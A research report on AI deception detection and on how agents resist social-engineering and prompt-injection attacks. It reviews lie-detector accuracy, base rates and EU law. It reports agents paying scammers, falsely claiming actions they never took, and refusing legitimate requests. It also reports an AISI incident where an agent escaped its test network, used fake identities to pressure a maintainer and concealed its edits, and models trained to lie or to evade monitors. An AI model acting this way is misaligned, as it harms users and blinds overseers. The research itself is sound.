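# Can AI systems detect deception, and how robust are they to manipulation into harmful actions?

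## What counts as deception and manipulation, and how both are measured

Deception detection is the task of judging whether a statement or behaviour is deliberately misleading. Psychologists have run experiments on how well people do it since the 1940s, and computer scientists have built software to do it for about 25 years. People now also ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a witness, a product review or another AI system is truthful. They also connect these models to email, bank accounts and files and let them act, so a fraudster can try to fool the software that pays an account holder's bills instead of the account holder.

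This report asks whether AI systems can tell when someone is deceiving them, and how often attempts to manipulate them into harmful actions succeed. A system can be good at detecting deception but easy to manipulate, or the reverse, so researchers need to define and measure the two separately.

### Lies, deception, persuasion and manipulation

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but intends others to take as true. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the traditional definition. Lying depends on what the speaker believes, whether or not that belief is correct. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and believes it, he has not lied, even if the enemy has none. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in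 the cemetery, thinking the man is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

The same distinction between errors and lies applies to machines. A language model that gives the wrong year for a treaty has made an error. Calling it a lie requires some reason to think that the model had the right year available and gave the wrong one anyway. Such reasons are hard to find, and much of the research on lying by language models is an attempt to find them.

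Deception is broader than lying because it includes any means of deliberately causing someone to believe something false. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before, and her answer leads John to believe that she hasn't seen him. People can also deceive by staying silent, or by wearing a police uniform when they are not police officers. Deceiving, unlike lying, requires success, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but not deception.

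The traditional definition of lying requires the liar to address a person, which fits AI badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things nobody can lie to. Under this rule, a fraudster who sends an invented story to an AI system doesn't lie to the system, though he may lie to its owner through it, as a person can lie to a bank by entering false answers at a cash machine. Dropping the requirement is simpler and changes no test results. Some philosophers also count as lies bald-faced denials that the speaker expects nobody to believe, but these are rare in fraud because a fraudster wants to be believed.

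Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone thinks or does by communicating with them. It can be legitimate. Rational persuasion, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny. Manipulation gets a person or an AI system to act by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions, rather than by giving them good reasons. For example, a doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug is using rational persuasion, while a salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating the customer through deception.

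The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the line between deception and manipulation is disputed. It describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. That definition excludes some tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, such as continual nagging and the open threat to withdraw a friendship, because their victims usually know what is going on. Excluding them would be a mistake with AI systems, since an attacker whose false story fails can keep pressing. Security researchers use the term social engineering for manipulation through false identity, trust, urgency or emotion, without a technical exploit.

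### What an agent is, and who can address it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one fragment of a word at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful ones. By itself it produces only text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools such as email, a browser, payments or a command line. The surrounding software gives the model a list of the tools. When the model's output contains a request to use one, the software carries out the request, for example by making a bank transfer, then adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

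Several parties can influence what the model does next:

- The developer trains the model and usually writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation.
- The owner sets the agent up and has authority over it.
- The user types requests. Owner and user are often the same person, but a customer who writes to a shop's agent uses it without owning it.
- A stranger can send the agent a message if it reads an inbox that is open to the public.
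- Web pages, attachments and other documents also put words in front of the model, although their writers may never have heard of this particular agent.

All of this except the training reaches the model as one long sequence of text. Labels mark where each piece came from, and training teaches the model to give the system prompt more weight than an email. But the model applies that ranking through the same learned process that produces its other output, which can fail.

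The main kinds of attack differ in how the attacker reaches the model. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent processes, so that it follows them instead of its user's. Social engineering requires neither a user's access nor planted instructions, because the attacker only needs a way to message the agent and a story to tell it. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated attacks on personal agents, isolated social engineering by allowing the attacker only to send messages from outside the user's device. The attacker could not edit the system prompt or tamper with what the tools returned, so any payment was the agent's own decision.

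### Measuring detection

Lie detectors are usually compared with human performance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 research documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people watched or listened to 16 strangers, each speaking for under a minute, and judged who was lying without training or equipment. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would score 50%. People averaged 54%, recognising 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

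Those figures are enough to introduce most of the measures. Suppose that a judge with the average person's ability hears 100 truths and 100 lies:

| | Judged true | Judged a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 truths | 61 | 39 |
| 100 lies | 53 | 47 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right, here (61 + 47) / 200, or 54%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that the judge wrongly flags, here 39%. Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. It is measured by the share of statements judged true, here (61 + 53) / 200, or 57%, when only half were true.

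The 54% figure varies little from one experiment to the next. Among 292 groups of judges, the best averaged 73%, and fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. But these judges had little evidence beyond a stranger's words and manner. Judging whether a story is true is much easier for someone who can call the hospital it names, or for an AI agent that can look up a phone number.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of lies among all the cases a detector sees. A judge who calls everything true scores 50% in the table above. If only 10 statements in 100 are lies, the same judge scores 90% without catching any of them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text classifiers average 83.6% accuracy where one class makes up 90% of the cases, which is worse than always choosing the larger class.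 When lies are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low.

The share of lies caught also depends on the threshold for calling a statement a lie. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges who caught more lies also tended to misjudge more truths (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths). The studies differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and little in how well they could tell a lie from a truth. Software involves the same tradeoff. If a program gives each statement a suspicion score and its operator lowers the score that triggers an alarm, the program will catch more lies but also flag more truths.

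AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random truth. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two truths score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and a truth, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that any threshold will catch enough lies at a tolerable false-positive rate.

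All of these numbers depend on knowing which statements were lies. Researchers call this knowledge the ground truth, and it is often less certain than the precision of the numbers suggests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a collection of courtroom videos labeled by trial outcome, where a guilty verdict marks the clip as deceptive. If a court convicts an honest defendant, a detector that correctly classifies the defendant as truthful is marked wrong.

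### Measuring what the agent does

Suppose an agent handles messages and payments for its owner. Someone writes from an unknown number, claiming to be the owner's cousin. They say that they are in hospital abroad, that their phone was stolen, and that they need a deposit so treatment can begin. The story is false. The agent can search the owner's contacts, write to the family and send money. Words such as "suspect" are shorthand here for what the agent writes and which tools it uses.

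| What the agent does | Detects the deception? | Sends the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the story and pays | No | Yes |
| Writes that the story looks suspicious, checks nothing and pays | Yes, in words | Yes |
| Checks with a relative's account that an accomplice controls, then pays | No, because the check misleads it | Yes |
| Refuses, as it refuses every request for money | No | No |
| Reaches the real cousin, learns that the story is false and refuses | Yes | No |

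The standard measure of the last column is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in the harmful action. When He and colleagues ran 160 attacks in Chinese against GPT-6, 27 ended in a loss of money or sensitive information, a rate of 16.9%. Small and ruinous losses count equally toward this rate, so they also recorded the amounts lost.

When AI agents go through with a scam, they have often voiced suspicion first. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on six language models on working copies of scam websites. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams. When given an ordinary errand on the same sites, such as booking a rental, they took the harmful step in 11% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. In 45% of those failures, the agent had named a specific risk beforehand. The direct question may have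 prompted some of the recognition, so the 97% does not prove that the agents recognized the scams while running errands. The written warnings are better evidence that they did, because they come from the failed runs themselves.

Part of the explanation may be that an agent does not use what it has read when it makes a decision. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, asking them whether to stop when they were about to confirm a harmful action. Agents answered that they should stop in 29% to 45% of cases when the decisive fact was on the current page, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier.

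Checking claims is a separate skill, which He and colleagues score as the share of checkable claims that an agent checked with its tools. No untrained model reached 32%. Checking does not always help. In their hardest scenarios, accomplices controlled the channels through which an agent could verify a story. Some agents sensibly contacted the family, received a false confirmation, and went ahead with more confidence than before.

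Careful tests identify payments and disclosures from the software's log rather than from the agent's own account, because an agent may claim actions it never took. He et al. counted these "ungrounded action claims", in which an agent says it has done something, such as telephoning the police, without having called a tool to do it. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 of them across the 160 Chinese tasks.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence of detection. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), which adds material such as images to the attacker's messages, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in only 8.9% of its Chinese tasks, although the model missed 52.6% of the multimodal deception. Models that resist attacks may also refuse legitimate requests, which can be a serious drawback for their owners. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest attack success rates in the tests by He and colleagues, at 18.1% in Chinese,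 but it refused 45% of legitimate requests from real contacts, even when every means of checking them was available.

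## Judging whether a person is lying

Untrained people do little better than guessing when they judge whether a stranger is lying. The most effective methods for improving on this focus on the person's words instead of their gestures and expressions. People describing something that happened to them tend to mention more places, times and sensations than people inventing an event, and liars tend to avoid details that someone could check. Human coders who score transcripts for such features reach about 70% accuracy, according to Loconte and colleagues, but reading and scoring every transcript takes a lot of work.

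Researchers have therefore tried to automate this work. Most have trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on statements they knew or assumed to be true or false. More recently, some have asked a general-purpose language model to judge such statements.

### How researchers build a lie detector

In an October 2026 meta-analysis, Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports describing 6,136 such programs. They pooled the results of 3,653 programs and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for test sets in which half of the statements are lies. Most of the reports follow a similar procedure, and decisions at each step affect how accurate a program appears.

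The procedure starts with statements that the researchers know to be true or false. In a mock-crime experiment, for example, some participants carry out a staged theft and others don't, so the experimenters know who is lying when everyone denies it. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements that the researchers could verify like this. In another 38%, the researchers told some participants to lie and others to be honest, but had little control over what they wrote. People who try to be honest may still add false details, and people who invent a story often borrow from true memories. In a further 26%, the researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the impressions of human annotators. A classifier trained on such impressions learns the signs that people mistake for lying along with the real ones.

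Accuracy varied with the quality of the labels. Compared with verified statements, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher for unverifiable statements from experiments and 5.2 points lower for statements whose labels researchers inferred from plausible evidence, such as court decisions. For the least reliable labels, the estimated accuracy was 12.8%, far worse than guessing, but Loconte and colleagues advise caution about this number. Almost all of those statements came from material found online, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source.

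The subject matter is just as important. Fake reviews were the topic of 42% of the reports, and a quarter of all reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score well by learning to tell travellers' writing from paid workers' writing, which would not help it judge a witness statement. Most reports (64%) also studied entirely invented stories, whereas liars outside the laboratory more often change one part of an otherwise true story.

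Next, the researchers turn each text into numbers. The simplest way is to count features such as pronouns or place names, or to count every word. Newer systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This change has made little difference to accuracy, which Loconte and colleagues estimate at 78.0% for counts of linguistic features, 79.5% for embeddings and 81.1% for plain word counts. (These estimates are higher than 74.4% because they reflect the actual mix of lies and truths in the datasets, which was often uneven.) A practical advantage of counting features is that someone accused of lying can ask which features led to the verdict and dispute them.

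The researchers then train a model on the numbers, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, did best, scoring 3.5 points higher than simple statistical methods. In most of those cases, researchers took a network that already processed language well and trained it further on lies and truths. Large language models scored 1.2 points lower than the simple methods, but that comparison rests on only 12 reports, and researchers mostly prompted the large models without training them for the task. The literature search also ended with 2025, so the result provides little evidence about models released since.

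Finally, the researchers test the detector on statements it has not seen, usually from the same dataset as the training statements. Only 24% of the models were tested on a separate dataset, where accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average. Some detectors do much worse. In earlier studies that Loconte and colleagues cite, a model that could recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about what people intended to do. Anyone who buys a detector faces a similar problem, because they will use it on customers or witnesses who did not write the training data.

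None of these tests involved a liar who was trying to beat the software. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) took statements that a trained classifier had judged correctly and confidently, and had people and a language model reword them. The classifier's accuracy on the reworded statements fell below 50%.

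### Whether accuracy has reached a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues argue that lie detection from words has a ceiling of about 70% to 75%. Their main evidence is that very different methods have similar accuracy. Hand-coding of transcripts reaches about 70%, interviews that make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, and software reaches 74.4%. Accuracy barely rose as researchers moved from counting words to neural networks, so the limit is probably how much evidence a short text contains about whether its author is lying, rather than the software. Even one of the better clues, the presence of checkable details, separates lies from truths with only about 60% accuracy by itself.

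The argument has two weaknesses. An average over 3,653 good and bad models, tested on easy and difficult material, is a poor guide to what the best possible model could do. The figures for hand-coding are also less reliable than they look, because researchers often tested a scoring method on the same small sample they had used to develop it, which inflates accuracy. The agreement between the two figures could therefore be a coincidence.

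Loconte and colleagues think better data could raise the ceiling on accuracy, which they consider unlikely to rise under current research practices. They propose a single large collection of true and false statements in many languages and on many subjects. Most detectors so far have learned from one dataset and picked up its quirks. A model trained on every available kind of lie might find clues that hold across all of them. This idea has some support, as detectors built on online experiments were 18.5 points more accurate than those built on laboratory and other offline experiments, possibly because online experiments supply more training examples. But the two kinds of experiment also differ in who takes part and how, so the gap may have other causes.

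Better data could also lower the reported accuracy, at least at first, because scores are lower with verified labels than with unverified ones, and lower on new datasets than on familiar ones. Nobody has yet built the large collection, so its effect is unknown. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect 70% to 75% accuracy from a detector that uses only a person's words, though that is optimistic when those words differ much from its training data.

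### Asking a language model for a verdict

An organisation that wants to check statements may not train a classifier, since anyone can paste a statement into a chatbot and ask whether it is true. Early chatbots were nearly useless for this because of their truth bias. In a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock, GPT-3.5 judged 99% of statements true when asked a neutral question and identified about 1% of the lies.

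Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested whether newer models do better. They gave eight models the same 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked about each review using three different prompts, for 4,800 judgments in total. The first prompt asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second began with a warning that the text might be deceptive, and the third told the model that half of the reviews were fake. The table gives the results of the first two prompts for the six models in the main comparison. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer.

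| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Judged true, neutral prompt | Accuracy, with warning | Judged true, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.0% | 57.5% | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 69.5% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 52.5% | 92.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 54.5% | 94.5% | 55.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 62.5% | 79.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
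| DeepSeek V3 | No | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50.5% | 53.5% |

The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. With the neutral prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged two thirds of the reviews true. With the warning, it judged 71% of the same reviews fake, and its accuracy fell by ten points. Whoever writes the prompt therefore affects how readily the model calls a review fake, perhaps without realising it. The warning improved o3's accuracy to 74.5%, about the average for trained classifiers, although o3 had seen no labeled examples.

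Across all three prompts, the reasoning models in the table judged 59% of reviews true and the others 71%. Barkett and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning interrupts a default assumption of honesty. DeepSeek R1 does not fit this explanation, because it judged many more reviews true than its non-reasoning counterpart V3. Barkett and colleagues also interpret high truth bias as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. However, no user in the experiment expressed an opinion for the models to agree with, so a high threshold for calling something a lie explains the results just as well. The choice of reviews is another weakness. They have been public since 2011, so the models were probably trained on them, and they confound fake reviews with paid workers' writing, as described above.

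Truth bias can turn into its opposite when the material changes. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google released in 2024, judged recordings of people. The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements true. When people had been questioned about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. In one study, it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University account of the research. Telling the model to judge as a particular kind of person, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference.

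The lowest accuracy in the 12 studies is 15.9%, on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. That test used a realistic base rate, with mostly honest interviewees. A detector that calls nearly everyone a liar is much less accurate when few people are lying than when half are. For example, a detector that correctly labels 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths is 53% accurate if half of the statements are lies, but 23% accurate if one in 20 is a lie.

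The models may have done badly because nobody had told them what to look for. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested this by giving four language models material on seven psychological theories of deception. They collected 50 publications, mostly chosen by the theorists or close colleagues, and divided them into short passages. For each statement, a search program picked the six most relevant passages from one theory and added them to the prompt. With 700 statements, seven theories, four models, and runs with and without the passages, the study produced 39,200 judgments.

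The passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. However, the models always had some theory to work with, because the system prompt included a short summary of it even in the runs without passages. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of adding passages to that summary.

The choice of theory affected how often the models judged statements to be lies much more than it affected their accuracy. Truth-default theory holds that people normally assume others are honest because most communication is honest. Models that used it judged 88% of statements true, with 58% accuracy. The verifiability approach tells judges to look for details that someone could check. Models that used it judged only 32% true, with 55% accuracy. According to Markowitz and Levine, a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they lacked evidence, but no additional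 evidence.

Even these modest accuracy figures overstate how well the models told truths from lies. Of the 700 statements, 416 were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 59.4%, more than the models achieved with any of the seven theories. Averaging the share of truths recognised and the share of lies recognised corrects for this imbalance. On that measure, the models scored 53% both with and without the passages.

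The most encouraging result for prompted models comes from Miah and colleagues, who varied whether the models received text, audio or video. According to Markowitz and Levine's summary, accuracy reached nearly 80% on the courtroom recordings, though the labels for these are only as reliable as the verdicts. The models did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. They were more accurate when the prompt included labeled examples of lies and truths. Markowitz and Levine's own models, which received only transcripts and no examples, scored around 60% on statements from the same trials.

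Language models may also judge whether a statement is accurate when asked whether the writer is lying. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the explanations that a model from the French company Mistral gave for its verdicts. The model rarely discussed whether a writer meant to deceive and relied mostly on whether the claims were accurate. When it wrongly called an honest statement deceptive, its most common explanation was that the writer had misrepresented facts or science. A model that judges this way will label sincerely mistaken people as liars and miss liars whose claims sound right. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict, but the pattern is a reason to ask for fact-checking and lie detection separately.

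Some of these results are probably out of date, because Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models whose exact accuracy and truth bias are a poor guide to current ones. Results can differ greatly even between models that the same company released in the same month, as they did for o3 and GPT-4.1. The 2026 study is more informative because it included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three models in that study, although it also judged the most statements true. None of the studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better. The dependence on prompts and subject matter is more likely to persist, since it has appeared in every generation so far.

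### What an accusation is worth when lies are rare

Almost all of these experiments use a much higher proportion of lies than a detector would meet in ordinary use. This matters most to the people flagged as lying, because when lies are rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong. Suppose an insurer checks 1,000 statements, 5% of them lies, with a detector that correctly classifies 74.4% of both lies and truths. It would flag about 37 lies and 243 true statements.

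There are 50 lies, and the detector catches about 37 of them. There are also 950 true statements, and it wrongly flags 25.6% of those, or about 243. Of the 280 people it accuses, only 37 are lying, so about 13% of its accusations are right. More generally, if *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of lies caught and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of accusations that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

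The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Lies among 1,000 statements | Lies caught | True statements flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 372 | 128 | 74% |
| 200 | 149 | 205 | 42% |
| 50 | 37 | 243 | 13% |
| 10 | 7 | 253 | 3% |

If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, a detector would have to classify 95% of the lies and 95% of the truths correctly for half of its accusations to be right. No approach that judges words alone comes close to that accuracy on average.

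Raising the threshold for calling a statement a lie can make a detector's accusations more reliable, but it also makes the detector miss more lies. Across the three prompts used by Barkett and colleagues, GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of genuine reviews and 16% of fake ones. If it performed the same way on the insurer's statements, it would flag about 19 honest people and 8 liars. About 30% of its accusations would be right, more than twice the share for the balanced detector, but it would miss 42 of the 50 lies.

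A detector of this quality is therefore more useful for deciding whom to check than for deciding whom to believe. An insurer that investigated only the 280 flagged statements would check less than a third of all statements and still find about three quarters of the lies. About 13 of the 720 unflagged statements, or fewer than 2%, would be lies. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how an investigation treats the 243 honest people who were flagged. A request for a receipt is a minor inconvenience, but a delayed payment or a note on their file could do real harm.

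### How people use the verdicts

A common safeguard is to let the software advise and a person decide. This helps only if people can recognise when the software is wrong, and experiments suggest they can't.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) asked 373 people to judge whether statements about events such as car accidents and surgery were true or lies. Each statement came with a verdict from what participants believed was an AI lie detector. The detector was fictitious, and the experimenters set its accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for others. Each verdict was a position on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on an identical slider.

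People followed the accurate detector more closely than the inaccurate one, but not closely enough to match its performance. The accurate detector alone had an AUROC of 0.90, while participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. Participants who saw the inaccurate detector's verdicts scored 0.57, and that detector alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the damage came from participants rejecting the detector's accusations. When the detector called a statement a lie, participants moved its score an average of 19 points towards the truth on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, they moved the score only 5 points towards a lie. They disagreed most with the most confident accusations. Part of this comes from how disagreement was measured, because a participant who chooses a middling answer ends up further from an extreme verdict than from a cautious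 one. But that would affect both types of verdict equally, and disagreement grew with the detector's confidence only for accusations.

People may have good reasons to hesitate before calling someone a liar. A false accusation harms the accused and embarrasses the accuser, and outside the laboratory most statements are honest. In this experiment half of the statements were lies, so the caution that serves people well in daily life made them less accurate. Overconfidence also contributed, as participants who thought they could outperform the detector departed further from its verdicts. The experimenters assigned the detector's confidence at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. A real detector's confidence may indicate how likely it is to be right, in which case people who ignored it would lose more accuracy.

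Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere that supports the same conclusion. A trained classifier was 69% accurate by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust its verdicts within limits or overrule them entirely.

People who seek out a lie detector's verdict may accept it too readily. Benke's *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* reports an experiment in which people were reluctant to accuse others of lying until a lie-detection algorithm was available. When they could choose whether to consult it, 31% did, and most of them followed its advice. People who chose to see its predictions were also more likely to accept an accusation than people who received one without asking. Staff in a fraud department that has bought a lie detector are probably more like those who chose to see the predictions,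 so they may accept too many accusations. If few of the people they assess are lying, most of those accusations would be false.

### AI lie detectors in EU law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes "polygraphs or similar tools" that use AI as high-risk, but does not ban them outright, when law-enforcement authorities use them or when public authorities use them in migration, asylum and border control. The tools remain unlawful where other European or national law forbids them. These two categories cover only public authorities and those acting for them, so they exclude an insurer that uses such a tool to screen claims. Other parts of the Act may apply to private uses such as recruitment.

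Developers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of their data, document how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including lie detectors (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

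The Act requires overseers to be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. The experiments with human judges suggest that the power to overrule a system is not enough by itself, since people who had only the statement and an accurate detector's verdict made final judgments that were less accurate than the detector's own. An official who can request a hospital record or phone a witness is in a better position, because that evidence can show whether a particular verdict is wrong.

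## Judging whether a language model is lying from what it says

In July 2026, an AI agent created several fake identities to try to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had given the agent a cybersecurity challenge to solve on a simulated network. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The agent went beyond that network, researched the project's maintainers and used the fake identities to pressure one of them to approve its code. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), when someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

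AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse, a combination the public doesn't get. In 122 runs with seven models, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, all in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm, but it discovered the behaviour about three days after it began, and only because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. A detector that could recognise lies in what the agents wrote might have alerted the team sooner.

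AISI also cannot say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its messages were closer to role-play than to lying. The same uncertainty affects all research on lying by language models, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

### Finding out what a model believes

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they can label as lies or truths. They usually start by asking the model a question when it has no reason to lie, and treat its answer as its belief. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) kept only the questions a model answered correctly when asked plainly. They then told the model to lie, and counted wrong answers to these questions as lies. If a model says the Eiffel Tower is in London just after saying it is in Paris, the wrong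 answer is probably not a mistake.

One correct answer could be a lucky guess, so later studies sample several answers to each question. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sampled five from a model acting as an ordinary assistant, and discarded questions on which it disagreed with the facts. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Anthropic researchers Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) required at least 15 of 20 answers to be correct in some of their tests.

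These checks rule out most errors, but a model can state a known falsehood without trying to mislead anyone. If a user writes "Respond incorrectly: What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Toronto", it has followed an instruction. Wang and colleagues still call this a lie, because their definition requires only that the model believes the statement to be false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also requires an incentive, but this can be an order to lie or a goal that lying would serve, such as selling a product. Most research on lying by models uses a broad definition like these, rather than the ordinary one, because intent is even harder to establish than belief. As a result, many of the "lies" in these experiments are falsehoods the model produced on request.

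Role-play raises a similar problem. A model whose system prompt tells it to play a conspiracy theorist will say that the government filmed the Moon landing on a set. von Klinski and colleagues label this a lie because the same model says the opposite when it acts as an ordinary assistant. They include role-play because the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. This standard is sensible for a company whose chatbot talks to customers, but it works less well for finding models that deceive to get something, since a model playing a conspiracy theorist gains nothing from being believed.

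### Objections to the labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack reliable examples of the deception that worries them most, in which a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve some outcome. Many apparent examples could be reflexes. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise do so without any idea of what those users believe.

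It can be difficult to tell whether a model is acting from reflex or strategy, even when its behaviour looks cunning. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or just acquired a habit of criticising some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, including what the model has reason to think about its target, and see whether its behaviour changes.

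Fictional scenarios also make lying hard to judge. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK's rules count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts. It often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so this does not prove that it recognized the scenario as artificial while responding to it.

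A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and the usual labelling method would penalise a detector for correctly not flagging it as a lie.

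In other cases the model may be trying to refuse. Some researchers have asked models multiple-choice questions and told them that a correct answer would help the user cause harm. Google's Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it did so to obstruct the user. A model that meant to deceive would be unlikely to admit this. Wang and colleagues' version of this test has the same weakness. Claude often refused such questions until the researchers forced its reply to begin with an opening bracket, and a wrong answer may then have been the closest it could come to refusing.

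These objections matter less to someone who wants to stop a shopping assistant from misleading customers, since a false claim about a product does the same damage whether or not the model planned to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that developers can measure and train away much of this kind of deception without settling what the model intended. The objections are much more serious for anyone who wants assurance that a capable model is not hiding its goals, because a detector tested on models that were following instructions or writing fiction may fail on a model that deceives for its own purposes.

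### Training models to lie and checking their beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of AISI tried to answer the objection about belief. They first surveyed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to conceal something. For most of the families, they found limited evidence that the models believed what they were denying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the sentence by reflex. Detectors may have failed on such models because the models weren't lying.

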